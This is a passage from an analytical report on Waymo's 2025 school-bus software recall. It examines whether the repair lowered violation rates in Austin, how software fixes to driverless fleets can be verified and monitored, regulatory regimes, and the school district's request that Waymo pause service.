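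2. **The agency's own test.** Staff at NHTSA's vehicle research center compared cars with and without the update while the camera was obscured. They could not identify any difference in when the sequence of driver warnings began.
3. **The design of the remedy.** Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) reports that one part required drivers to opt in and allowed them to reverse it. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left later updates out of the recall.

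The test is especially useful because it compared the old and new software under the same conditions. The crash count alone can't show whether the remedy works, because some crashes would be expected even with a good one. A similar test of Waymo's cars would be harder for NHTSA to arrange, because Waymo owns its fleet and controls the software, whereas Tesla sells its cars to the public. The agency would need Waymo's help to compare the old and repaired versions beside a real school bus.

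NHTSA also examined what it called remedy permanence. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of its stricter checks on driver attention and the period over which the car sampled the driver's behavior, and the agency wanted to know why and what effect this had. For Waymo, the equivalent question is whether every release since November 2025 has prioritized the instruction to stay stopped for a school bus over the instruction to clear the way.

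The Tesla query has been slow. NHTSA sent its information request on May 7, 2024, with answers due on July 1. The agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave Tesla more time for some of the answers on August 21.

Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or about 98.8%, by late January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A vehicle counts as remedied once it has the update, whether or not the update works. Waymo had updated 100% of its recalled vehicles before it filed its recall.

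NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding in the Tesla query, more than two and a half years after opening it. If RQ26006 stayed open as long, it would still be open in the spring of 2029.

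## Whether the repair lowered the rate of violations

In Austin, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses almost as often in the two months after the November 2025 update as they had before it. Reported violations fell sharply from mid-January 2026, and if Waymo is right that it has received no citations since March, the rate has stayed very low. The cars have probably improved, but the fall came too late to attribute it confidently to the update.

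### Counts and rates

NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after November 17, 2025, compares the counts before and after that date, not the rates. The rate is the number of violations divided by exposure, the number of opportunities to commit one. If exposure grows fast enough, the count can rise even as the rate falls.

If the cars had passed stopped school buses at the same weekly rate before and after the repair, about 73% of the incidents would have come after it, because that period is much longer. About 13 weeks passed between the faulty release of August 20, 2025, and the end of the repair. NHTSA opened the recall query almost a year after that, and on a typical school calendar, buses ran for about 36 weeks in between.

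NHTSA's "majority" could therefore mean that the rate fell sharply or that it rose sharply. If 51 of every 100 incidents came after the repair, the rate fell from 3.8 per school week to 1.4, a drop of more than 60%. If 90 of every 100 did, the rate more than tripled. These figures assume that all the earlier incidents happened after the August release. If NHTSA also counted older ones, the rate before the repair was lower than calculated here.

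The fleet was also driving more. By early 2026, Waymo was reporting more than four million miles a week, double NHTSA's figure from October 2025. At twice the mileage, cars running the same software would probably pass about twice as many stopped school buses a week.

Scrutiny increased too. Austin's school district reviewed its footage for Waymo cars only after the Atlanta incident, and NHTSA did not send Waymo its detailed questions until December 2025. The added scrutiny matters less in Austin than in places that depend on witnesses or Waymo's own reports, because Austin's cameras were already recording every kind of vehicle.

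Waymo makes the same point about its crash statistics, telling readers to look at incidents per mile because more driving brings more collisions. But miles are a poor measure of exposure to school buses. A robotaxi on a freeway, or on any street at midnight, has almost no chance of meeting a stopped bus. If Waymo doubled its mileage by adding night rides and freeway trips, its violations per mile would halve even if its cars drove no better around buses. Counting violations per week has a similar weakness, because it ignores how many cars are on the road and whether schools are open.

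The best measure is the number of encounters, meaning the times a car comes upon a stopped bus and the law requires it to stop. The count has to include cars approaching from the front where the law requires oncoming traffic to stop, since nearly 64% of the illegal passes in the latest national survey came from that direction. It also has to include buses that the software failed to recognize, because those encounters are the most likely to end in a violation.

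NHTSA has asked Waymo for encounter counts, but none are public. The calculations below use school weeks, with mileage as a check.

### Austin before and after the repair

By November 14, 2025, Austin's cameras had recorded 19 violations in 13 weeks of school, which Austin ISD described as an average of 1.5 a week. The pass on January 12 brought the district's total to 24. The five new violations came in about five and a half school weeks, assuming no buses ran in Thanksgiving week or for two weeks around New Year. That is 0.9 a week, which looks like an improvement of more than a third.

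Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The later period makes up 5.5 of the 18.5 weeks, or about 30%. If the rate had not changed, about seven of the 24 violations would have fallen in that period on average, and five or fewer would have fallen there about 24% of the time.

The figures also do not rule out a large improvement. Of the 24 violations, about four would be expected in the later period if the repair had halved the rate, and seven if it had changed nothing. The actual count was five, so the comparison cannot show whether the repair helped.

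The dates allow a better calculation. The district's count of 24 left out the January 14 pass, which belongs in the later period. The five violations during the rollout could belong to either period. The table shows how these choices change the result and extends the comparison to March 25, when the latest violation in the public record occurred.

| Comparison | Before | After | Chance of so few afterwards if the rate had not changed |
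|---|---|---|---|
| To mid-January, using the district's total of 24 | 19 in 13 weeks | 5 in 5.5 weeks | 24% |
| To January 14, with that day's pass added | 19 in 13 weeks | 6 in 5.6 weeks | 34% |
| To January 14, leaving out the rollout | 14 in 11.4 weeks | 6 in 5.6 weeks | 49% |
| To March 25 | 19 in 13 weeks | 7 in 14.6 weeks | 0.7% |
| To March 25, leaving out the rollout | 14 in 11.4 weeks | 7 in 14.6 weeks | 3% |

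Excluding the rollout period, the cars committed 1.2 violations a week before the repair and 1.1 a week in the two months after it. In January, FOX 7 Austin quoted Waymo as saying it had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update". Austin's citations did not support this claim, though Waymo may have had data on encounters with school buses that did.

The result is different over the longer comparison. By March 25 the weekly rate since the repair was about 60% lower than before the rollout, and a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. This assumes the record of violations is complete, but NHTSA's list of eight Austin citations may imply one more violation after the repair. Adding it would raise the 3% in the last row to about 5%.

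The fall looks larger when adjusted for mileage. EVMagz reported 3.22 million driverless miles in Austin through June 2025. Waymo reported 10.722 million through December 2025 and 21.064 million through June 2026. The cars therefore drove about 7.5 million miles in the second half of 2025 and 10.3 million in the first half of 2026. Violations per mile fell by about 70% between those two periods.

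Nearly all of this drop came after mid-January. Six of the seven violations happened in the first 5.6 school weeks after the repair, and only one in the next nine. If the rate had been steady over the whole period, the chance of a split this uneven would have been about 1.5%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence against a steady rate, because the dividing date was chosen after looking at the data. Still, an update that was on every car by November 17 should have started working in November. A later change fits the dates better, although Waymo has not said that it made one in January.

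### No citations since March

If Waymo has indeed received no citations since March, that record can be used to estimate how often violations might still be happening, because a long enough period without one sets an upper limit on the rate.

Austin's schools had about eight weeks of classes left from April 1, assuming the year ended in late May. The next school year began soon after August 17, when *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts* (Aldis, 2026) reported on preparations for the first day. About 12 more weeks passed before NHTSA opened its query on November 6, for a total of about 20 school weeks.

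For this kind of record, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If violations happen independently at a steady average rate of *r* per week, the chance of seeing none in *n* weeks is e^(−rn). That chance drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the highest rate that reasonably fits the record is about 3/*n*. For 20 weeks without a violation, this is 0.15 violations a week, or about one every seven school weeks.

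The cars committed about 1.5 violations a week in autumn 2025. At that rate, Austin's cameras would have caught about 29 in those 20 weeks. At the lower average rate between the repair and March 25, they would have caught about ten, and the chance of catching none would have been less than one in 10,000. Waymo's claim, if true, would therefore be strong evidence that the cars now pass fewer stopped buses in Austin than they did in the first months after the repair.

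The record shows less clearly when the improvement happened. Between mid-January and March 25, the cars committed one known violation in nine school weeks. At that rate, we would expect about two in the following 20 weeks, with about an 11% chance of none. The cars may have improved again in the spring, or they may have maintained the lower rate they had reached by late January.

The calculation holds only if the district's cameras kept working and its police kept mailing tickets in the same way. A pass in late October might not have produced a ticket by the time Waymo made its statement, but dropping the last two weeks to allow for that delay raises the ceiling only from 0.15 to 0.17 a week.

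The end of the citations is evidence that the repair worked only if Waymo's cars also kept meeting stopped school buses at least as often as before. The increase in Austin mileage suggests that they did, at least until June. *Austin ISD restores neighborhood bus stops for middle schoolers* (Shen, 2026) reports a change that probably led the cars to meet more stopped buses in the autumn. But Waymo could have routed its cars away from buses, which would have stopped the citations even if the cars behaved no better when they met one. Counts of these encounters would show whether they became less frequent.

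The ceiling of 0.15 a week applies only to Austin, because a city without stop-arm cameras would probably issue few citations however its robotaxis behaved. Even in Austin, a clean record since March would not be enough to tell which software release was responsible for the improvement. NHTSA would also need to know which version each car was running at each encounter with a school bus.

### Comparisons with human drivers

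Waymo received 24 of the more than 7,000 citations that Austin's school district issued between August 2025 and mid-January 2026, or about 0.3%. Pickford, of the district's police, conceded that this seemed like a small number. Whether the share is small depends on how much of the city's driving Waymo does.

Koopman divides Waymo's 24 citations by its roughly 200 cars in Austin and gets 12%, compared with about 1% for human drivers in the area. Waymo did about 12 times worse on that measure.

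A robotaxi, however, spends far more of the day driving than a private car. Waymo drove 7.5 million miles in Austin in the second half of 2025. If it had 200 cars there, that is 37,500 miles per car, or 75,000 a year. If a private car covers about 12,000 miles a year, each robotaxi drove about as much as six private cars. Dividing Koopman's 12% by six reduces the gap to about twofold.

The true gap was probably somewhat wider, because much private driving happens when parents are commuting and school buses are out. Robotaxis also carry passengers late at night, so they may encounter fewer stopped buses per mile. The fleet and population figures are also rough. Waymo's cars were probably worse than Austin's average driver in the autumn of 2025, but by far less than a factor of 12.

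Up to mid-January, Waymo's cars averaged about 1.3 citations a week, twice the roughly 0.65 that human drivers would have received over the same distance. Waymo's claim about citations since March implies a rate of at most 0.15 a week, less than a quarter of that human figure. If the claim is correct and the cars did not simply meet fewer buses, they now probably break this law less often than the average driver in Austin.

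Pickford also noted that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second one. From this, Koopman concludes that human drivers are "more trainable" than a Waymo robotaxi.

The 98% figure is weak evidence that drivers learn from citations. Koopman estimates that only about 1% of drivers received one. If citations were issued at random and nobody learned from them, about 99% of the people who received one would still have avoided another. To show that citations worked, the district would have to compare drivers' behavior before and after they received them.

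A better argument is that a citation to one motorist doesn't change how others drive, whereas every Waymo car in Austin runs software from the same company. It is therefore fair to expect that Waymo can correct every car once it knows about a mistake. Austin's cameras recorded at least seven more passes after the company said it had done so. The fleet's 24 citations shouldn't be compared with one person's total, however, because the fleet drives as much as more than a thousand people.

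The January 12 incident also shows why total violations are a poor way to compare drivers. Waymo accounted for one pass and other drivers for five, but those totals leave out how many drivers stopped and waited. Nobody could estimate the usual human rate from this stop either, since it received attention because a robotaxi broke the law there.

### The national survey of illegal passing

The latest national figures come from a one-day survey by the association of state school transport directors, known as NASDPTS. School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026) reports that 101,334 bus drivers counted 56,024 illegal passes during the 2025–26 survey. That is 0.55 per bus, the lowest figure since the survey began in 2011. About 26% of the country's school bus drivers took part. Scaling their counts up to all drivers and a 180-day school year gives an estimate of about 38.4 million illegal passes,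 down from 39.3 million the year before.

Texas has a worse record than the country as a whole. TexEdNews' *Stopped Texas School Buses Were Illegally Passed an Average of 1.3 Times* says that bus drivers in the state reported an average of 1.3 illegal passes each on one day in April 2024. Participation varies by state, but the figure suggests that illegal passing is common on the roads where Waymo's cars have had most of their known violations.

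Neither figure gives a rate for human drivers that can be compared with Waymo's. School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'* notes that the survey does not account for traffic volume, the number of stops or the type of road. Michael Hout, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, told a conference that researchers also need to count the vehicles that stop legally. If one of 100 cars passes a stopped bus on a busy road and one of three passes a stopped bus on a quiet road, both bus drivers would report a single pass.

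Violations are also counted differently in the survey and in Austin. The district's 7,000 citations work out to about 0.15 per bus per school day, far below the survey averages for Texas and the country. Austin's motorists may be better behaved, but bus drivers in the survey also report every pass they notice, whereas the district mails a citation only after two reviews of the footage. Comparing Waymo's citations with the survey's estimate for human drivers would therefore make Waymo look better than it should, so the comparison has to use citations for both.

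### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo has often answered questions about school buses by pointing to its crash record, and its latest figures are slightly better than the twelvefold advantage it cited when it announced the recall. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than it estimates human drivers would have been over the same distance. They were also in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer that caused any injury.

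Waymo produced this analysis itself, but used crash reports that federal rules require and published enough detail for others to repeat the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found a large advantage for Waymo in a separate study of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans.

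Austin was the only one of the four markets in the study where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had driven little there by the end of 2024, so this result may not mean much. In Waymo's newer figures, its Austin cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers.

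These crash figures leave out illegal passes that hit nobody, so they don't measure whether a car stops for a school bus. Deaths from illegal passing are also very rare. NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that vehicles other than the buses struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, or fewer than four a year. Even if illegal passes caused all of those deaths, the survey's estimates imply only about one death for every ten million passes. Careless human drivers would probably injure nobody in a few dozen passes either, so the robotaxis' record is no evidence that they were passing safely.

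The same arithmetic supports part of Waymo's argument. If each pass carries a very small risk, the known violations take little away from the benefit of 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which is Waymo's estimate for its cars so far. That figure matters much more than the school bus citations for judging whether the whole fleet injures fewer people than human drivers would.

Waymo's crash record over 271.3 million miles does not show whether the repair lowered the rate of violations. Most of those miles came from other cities, and many came from software released before the August 2025 fault. The average over all that driving can stay excellent even if one release handles one situation badly. Waymo can also correct how the cars behave around buses without losing what helps them avoid crashes elsewhere, so the better record is no reason to accept the violations.

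Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver. Any driver, human or machine, would find this standard hard to meet in every rare event on the road. But a stopped school bus is a common event with a clear rule, and a careful driver who sees one will almost never pass it. The cars failed Koopman's standard in the autumn of 2025, regardless of what the average Austin motorist was doing, and a repair that brought them only to the human average would not have met it.

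## How to verify a software repair to a driverless fleet

In an ordinary recall, the main worry is that owners won't bring their cars in, so the usual measure of progress is the completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that have been repaired. When the repair replaces a familiar part such as a brake hose, a high completion rate is a fair sign that most of the danger is gone.

A company that owns its fleet can reach a 100% recall completion rate in days. In its flooded-road recall, Waymo immediately applied an interim remedy to nearly 3,800 cars without notifying customers, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. But that rate shows only that every car has the new software, and the faulty August 2025 release also reached every car. Waymo had put its freeway remedy on all its driverless cars by June 29, 2026, yet Rivers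 reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6.

To learn whether a repair works, engineers have to test how the cars behave at stopped school buses. The methods differ mainly in how realistic the encounters are and how many a company can run.

### Software versions and recorded incidents

The simplest check is whether each car is running the right software. A car can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file in the release changes, and the company can compare it with the expected value. This would help confirm the exact version that NHTSA has asked Waymo to give for each incident. A matching hash isn't evidence that the software works, and it can miss changes made outside the car, such as a new question on a remote worker's screen.

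Engineers can also replay a real violation by feeding its stored sensor data into the new software to see what it would have done. For the school bus repair, a replay could show whether the software detects the flashing lights, whether it still calculates that the car is in the way, and whether it decides to wait. The old software should go through the same recording as a control. If it also decides to wait, the replay has failed to reproduce the fault and can't show that the repair removed it.

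A replay is reliable only until the new software makes a different choice. If the original car drove on and the repaired software decides to wait, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the waiting car would have seen. Engineers would learn that the software correctly decided to wait, but not whether it would have kept the car still for another 40 seconds, which is a serious gap because the original fault made cars leave too early.

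Some simulators use machine learning to generate the views missing from a recorded drive. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of how simulation differs from real driving, cautions that such a simulator may match the recorded drive and still be wrong once the car departs from it.

Old incidents are also weak tests if engineers used them to build the repair, because software they adjusted until it handled 19 recordings from Austin will handle those 19 again. The same review recommends keeping evaluation data separate from the data used to train or calibrate the system. For example, Waymo could develop a repair with the Austin recordings and test it on the ones from Atlanta.

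### Simulated variations

Simulation lets engineers change one feature of an incident at a time. They can turn one violation on a bright morning into hundreds of scenes with lower sun, a wider road, a different bus or an oncoming car.

*Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a systematic way to test a software repair. The method takes a failure that another tool has found, extracts the pattern of events behind it, and generates new scenes that keep the pattern but change other details. After an update, engineers can rerun all the scenes to see whether the original failure mechanism persists, weakens or disappears.

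The method uses records from each run to separate violations caused by the original fault from similar ones with a different cause. A simulated car may pull away from a stopped school bus because it calculates that it is blocking a city bus, which is the fault Waymo reported, or because it missed the flashing lights. A test report should count both as failures but list them separately, since NHTSA's recall query depends on the same distinction.

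School buses are hard to simulate because so much depends on small visual details. A simulated lamp that is always clearly on or off would make the task easier than it is on the street. Running a million scenes would not correct that error, because every scene would contain it.

There is also no agreement on how much simulation is enough. *From Research to Practice* (2026) set out to answer questions from four practitioners at a company that tests automated driving. They asked how to establish that a simulator is credible, what measure of coverage would define "enough testing", and how to argue that testing is complete for an end-to-end system. Koopman and Cummings suspect that Waymo has moved towards an end-to-end design.

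### Tests with real buses

Engineers can test the repair on a closed course, using a real bus with real lamps and putting dummies where children would stand. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo already uses closed-course trials, followed by phased testing on public roads, when it expands its service. On the course, engineers can check whether the sensors, software and brakes work together, and repeat a difficult approach until they know how often the car fails. Unlike the data collection in an Austin parking lot, this test needs a pass mark that the company has set beforehand.

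Each closed-course run takes minutes and, as in the parking lot, a staged stop leaves out much of what happens on a real street. Engineers therefore need closed-course results mainly to check the simulator. If the course and the simulator give the same results in the same 100 approaches, engineers have better reason to trust the simulator in the thousands of approaches that nobody can stage.

Supervised driving tests the repair in real traffic. A trained specialist sits behind the wheel on school bus routes and takes over if the car makes a mistake. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo is already testing this way on freeways while its driverless cars stay off them. Koopman argues that Waymo should also use safety drivers near school buses until it is sure of the repair.

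This method can miss violations in two ways. A specialist who brakes early can hide a violation that the car would have committed, so the test should count every such intervention as a failure unless a simulation shows that the car would have stopped by itself. A test car that follows a bus along its route also approaches it mostly from behind, so the drivers would have to plan approaches from oncoming lanes and side streets, where some of the known violations happened.

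### Monitoring after release

Some failures appear only when thousands of cars are on the road, so testing has to continue after release. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW engineers describe a team that works around the clock to analyze every "minimal risk maneuver" in the fleet, in which a car brings itself to a safe stop. Reviewing these maneuvers is a sensible way to find cars in difficulty, but it would miss a car that wrongly drives past a school bus, because that car makes no such maneuver.

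General measures of danger may also miss a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on using following distance and time to collision as early signs of risk, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarizes documents on vehicle regulation. A robotaxi passing a bus in an empty lane would appear safe by both measures until a child stepped out. Waymo therefore needs a specific alarm for any car that moves past a stopped bus with active signals.

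Such an alarm can fail if it relies on the car's own software to detect the bus, because a bus that the software misses may not appear in the log. To find missed buses, Waymo could run a slower, more powerful detection program over stored video, or work with the school district to compare its cars' locations with those of the buses. Koopman notes that Austin's school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

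A staged rollout also allows a comparison of repaired and unrepaired cars on the same streets, past the same buses and in the same weather, for the few days before every car has the update. Austin's cameras recorded five violations during the November 2025 rollout. If repaired cars accounted for half of the encounters with stopped school buses in that period and the repair had no effect, the chance that all five violations would involve unrepaired cars is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Five violations are too few to establish whether the repair worked, but Waymo knows which software each car had and could publish how many of the five involved repaired cars.

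### Keeping the repair in later releases

A regression is a fault that appears or returns when new software breaks something that used to work. By Waymo's account, the original school bus fault was a regression, because a change to the cars' predictions caused an older feature to malfunction. Later updates could undo the repair in the same way. For example, retraining a model to predict pedestrians better could weaken the car's tendency to stay stopped, even if nothing specific to school buses changed.

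In its recall filing, Waymo does not tie the remedy to one software version. It says only that cars entering production later "receive the latest software release". This is adequate only if every later release keeps the repair. NHTSA touched on this problem in December 2025 when it asked Waymo whether it had withdrawn the unmodified software and whether the changed component was interchangeable with earlier versions.

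It makes more sense to define the remedy as a behavior than as a fixed software version. The car must stop for a school bus with active signals and stay stopped until it may legally proceed, and every later release must pass the same tests before it reaches the fleet. Requiring Waymo to keep the November 2025 version would make checking easy, but it would also block improvements to everything else the cars do.

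This could be expensive if each small update required weeks of driving. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* addresses which tests to rerun after an update. This choice is risky in a system built from learned models, because engineers may not foresee which behaviors a change will affect. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* proposes experiments that compare targeted retesting with a full repeat, counting both the physical testing saved and the important failures missed. Until such results exist, engineers should always rerun the school bus tests, because they cost little in simulation and a missed failure could kill a child.

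US recall rules do not require a manufacturer to retest a repair in later software releases. The manufacturer has to describe its remedy, and NHTSA enforces that duty. When Waymo filed the flooded-road recall before it had a final repair, NHTSA told it to supply the missing description in an amended report. But the description does not have to include a test that later releases must pass. If an update undid the school bus repair, Waymo would have to report a defect only after identifying one, and by then its cars might already have passed more stopped buses.

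### Koopman's case against Waymo's validation

Waymo said it had validated the update, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses. Koopman concludes that outsiders can't trust Waymo's validation process to catch even the problems the company has specifically tried to fix, and that they are right to ask for concrete evidence next time.

He extended the argument in June 2026 in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, which counts flooded roads, school buses and freeway construction zones as three cases in which Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and more incidents followed. He asks what has changed that would justify expecting the next quick fix to work, and whether other fixes have failed without reaching the news.

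The best reply is that Waymo's system for catching problems worked. Its field monitoring found the September 22, 2025, event without a citation, and its engineers noticed that violations were increasing. Every affected car had new software 18 days after the company's safety committee decided to release it. A recall that depended on workshop visits would have left some cars with the old software for months. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes continuous monitoring as central to Waymo's approach, intended to find hazards that testing before deployment has missed. If every urgent fix had to wait until the company was nearly certain it worked, cars would spend longer running software the company already knew was faulty.

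Koopman's count also has a selection problem. A quick fix that works produces no incidents and no headlines, so we can't tell from three public failures how often Waymo's fixes fail. The count would also miss any hidden failures, a possibility Koopman himself raises. Waymo could provide the missing data by publishing a list of its urgent safety updates, with the number of incidents before and after each one.

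Even so, the reply mostly concerns how quickly Waymo finds faults and distributes software, while Koopman objects to how it decides that a repair works. On school buses his argument is stronger, because violations in Austin continued at nearly the old rate for two months after the update. Fast distribution is a good reason to release a promising repair early, but Waymo should then treat the repair as provisional and keep testing it. Instead, the company told the school district on the last day of the rollout that it had fixed the problem.

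### Who could check

Waymo has to do most of the testing because it has the software, the recordings and the simulator. It also has a commercial interest in getting the repair approved quickly. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, found that companies decide whether to release automated driving software using a mixture of requirements, measurements and engineering judgment, with no universal threshold. The lack of a threshold is reasonable in a young field, but it lets a company decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

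NHTSA can demand those results, and in the Tesla query its own staff compared cars with and without the update. For Waymo, it could set the pass mark in advance and choose some of the scenarios without disclosing them to the company. The agency would need engineers who can evaluate a simulator, and it would need to borrow a bus for a few days. Both seem feasible. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations after its Austin investigation and could recommend such a test, but it can't require one.

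An independent assessor could run the test for NHTSA. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested the driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation on a standard set of everyday traffic scenarios. It found that the system failed to respond properly in eight of them, including one with a person crossing the street away from a crosswalk. Anyone can test Autoware because it is open-source, but an assessor would need Waymo's cooperation to test the company's system, and should be free to publish any failures.

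School districts have less technical knowledge, but they own the buses, employ the drivers and hold the camera footage. Koopman thinks they would be justified in asking to watch the validation of Waymo's next attempted repair. A district could confirm that the test used ordinary buses and realistic stops, but it could not tell from the roadside whether the car was running the same software as the fleet. Someone else would have to check the software's fingerprint.

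KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's motor vehicle department will keep Waymo off freeways until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

### Monitoring rules outside the United States

The European Union requires approval before a driverless vehicle goes into service. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which is in force and was last amended in March 2026, an approval authority or its technical service assesses the automated driving system. The manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime.

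The regulation distinguishes between in-service monitoring, where a manufacturer gathers data about safety on the road, and in-service reporting, where it gives data to the authorities. It also defines an identification number for the software relevant to the approval, which helps an authority match a car on the road to the software that the authority assessed.

The United Nations adopted similar rules for a much larger group of countries on June 24, 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties: audited safety management, credible test environments, continuous monitoring and reporting, and onboard data storage. An automated system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, which is close to the standard Koopman proposes.

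The UN rules for self-driving cars come in two forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, while Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries, such as the United States, that let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. January is more likely for Regulation 185, because new UN regulations of that kind normally take about six months to enter into force.

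Governments are still working out how to apply these rules. They held a first workshop in October 2026, and the European Commission has proposed changes to the parts on safety management and monitoring. In a paper for the same round of meetings, the UK pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. A requirement to obey traffic law does little to ensure that a vehicle stops for school buses if no assessor tests whether it does.

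The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds an authorized company responsible for how its vehicles drive and lets the government investigate them in use. Much of the Act depends on detailed rules that ministers still have to make, and the government has aimed for full operation in the second half of 2027.

UN News lists the United States as a supporter of the UN rules, but the technical regulation will bind American companies only if NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking. For now, NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance and accepting public comments until July 31, 2027. The proposed topics include remote assistance, testing methods and monitoring after deployment, all of which are relevant to robotaxis at school bus stops.

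Under routine reporting, Waymo would regularly send a regulator evidence of how its cars perform, without being asked. NHTSA instead learned of the Atlanta incident from the media and then had to ask for the rest. The foreign rules still would not have guaranteed a working repair, because none of them sets a pass mark for school buses.

### An illustrative test plan for the school bus repair

The following plan is an illustration, not a published standard. It uses Texas law and five features of a stop that could change how the car behaves:

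- **Approach:** from behind, oncoming, or from a side street.
- **Road:** two lanes, four undivided lanes, a center turn lane, or a physical divider.
- **Light and weather:** full daylight, low sun, dusk, night, or rain.
- **Bus:** seven models with different lamps and stop arms.
- **Pressure to move:** none, a city bus waiting behind, other drivers passing, or a wrong "No" from a remote worker.

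These make 3 × 4 × 5 × 7 × 4 = 1,680 combinations. A simulator can run them all. Running them all on a closed course would take 140 hours at five minutes each, but about 40 well-chosen tests can include every pair of conditions at least once. Running each of those 40 tests three times would take ten hours.

The car passes a run if it stops before reaching the bus and stays stopped until the bus moves off or its signals turn off. It fails if it only slows to 5 mph or stops alongside the bus. Texas law does not require a stop in the 140 combinations where the car is oncoming and on the far side of a divider. Engineers should check that the car keeps going in these runs, because software that stopped for every yellow vehicle would pass the other runs but block traffic.

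| Stage | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Every recorded violation in Austin and Atlanta, including some that the repair's engineers have not seen | The old software reproduces the error and the new software waits |
| Simulation | All 1,680 combinations | No violations |
| Closed course | 120 runs with real buses | No violations, and results that match the simulator |
| Supervised driving | 3,000 encounters on bus routes | No violations, and no human intervention that prevented one |
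| Staged release | Software fingerprints from every car, and a comparison of updated and waiting cars | Correct software on each updated car, and no violations by those cars |
| Monitoring | The first 30,000 driverless encounters | No violations |

The last two encounter counts come from the exact form of the rule of three. If a car fails in a fraction *p* of encounters, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The test must include enough encounters to bring that chance down to 5% when *p* is the highest acceptable failure rate.

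| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean encounters needed | Time if Austin's cars have 1,000 encounters a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Under two school days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Three school weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 school weeks |

The true number of encounters with stopped school buses is not public, so the weekly figure is based on the assumption that each of about 200 cars in Austin meets one per school day. On that assumption, the 1.5 violations a week in autumn 2025 amounted to about one in 700 encounters. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would be only slightly stricter than the rate that led to the recall, so the plan uses 1 in 10,000 for the final stage.

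Under a zero-failure rule, software that averages one violation per 100,000 encounters, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still have about a 26% chance of failing the final stage. The plan could allow one violation and keep the same confidence by raising the total to about 47,400 encounters. Engineers would still have to find the cause of that violation before the test continued.

These calculations treat each encounter as an independent sample of ordinary driving. Thousands of encounters with the same bus at the same quiet stop would reveal little about a four-lane road at dawn, so the encounters should be spread across routes, directions and weather. Simulated runs can't count as encounters, because a flaw in the simulator would affect every run.

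The largest practical difficulty is that Waymo may release new software several times in the 30 weeks that Austin alone would need to test one version. If all 2,895 vehicles in the recall query met buses as often as Austin's are assumed to, they would reach 30,000 encounters in just over two school weeks. Most of those encounters would happen in places without a camera on every bus, so the result would depend on Waymo's own detection of violations, which an outside assessor could check against Austin's footage.

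## Whether robotaxis should avoid school buses until the repair is proven

Proving that a software repair works can take months, and robotaxis may keep encountering school buses in the meantime. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were carrying students, and Waymo refused. A citywide pause would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented if human drivers had taken over most of the trips. But Waymo had less disruptive ways to keep its cars away from stopped buses, and it has not said that it used any of them.

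### The demand and the refusal

On November 20, 2025, three days after Waymo finished installing the repair, Austin ISD sent a letter to the company's lawyers. It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company had made "more in-depth software updates" and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. The district asked Waymo to agree by the end of the same day and said it was considering its legal remedies.

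On November 24, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo by email whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. She did not tell the company to stop. The district said on December 4 that Waymo had refused to halt operations, and Claims Journal (2025) reports that Waymo did not answer when Reuters asked why.

The only public explanation comes from the district, whose assistant police chief, Pickford, told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment". According to The Texas Tribune, he said company officials at a November meeting had initially rejected the view that the cars threatened students. Waymo has not published its own assessment, which may have drawn on the comparison with human drivers that its Field Safety Committee began on October 30.

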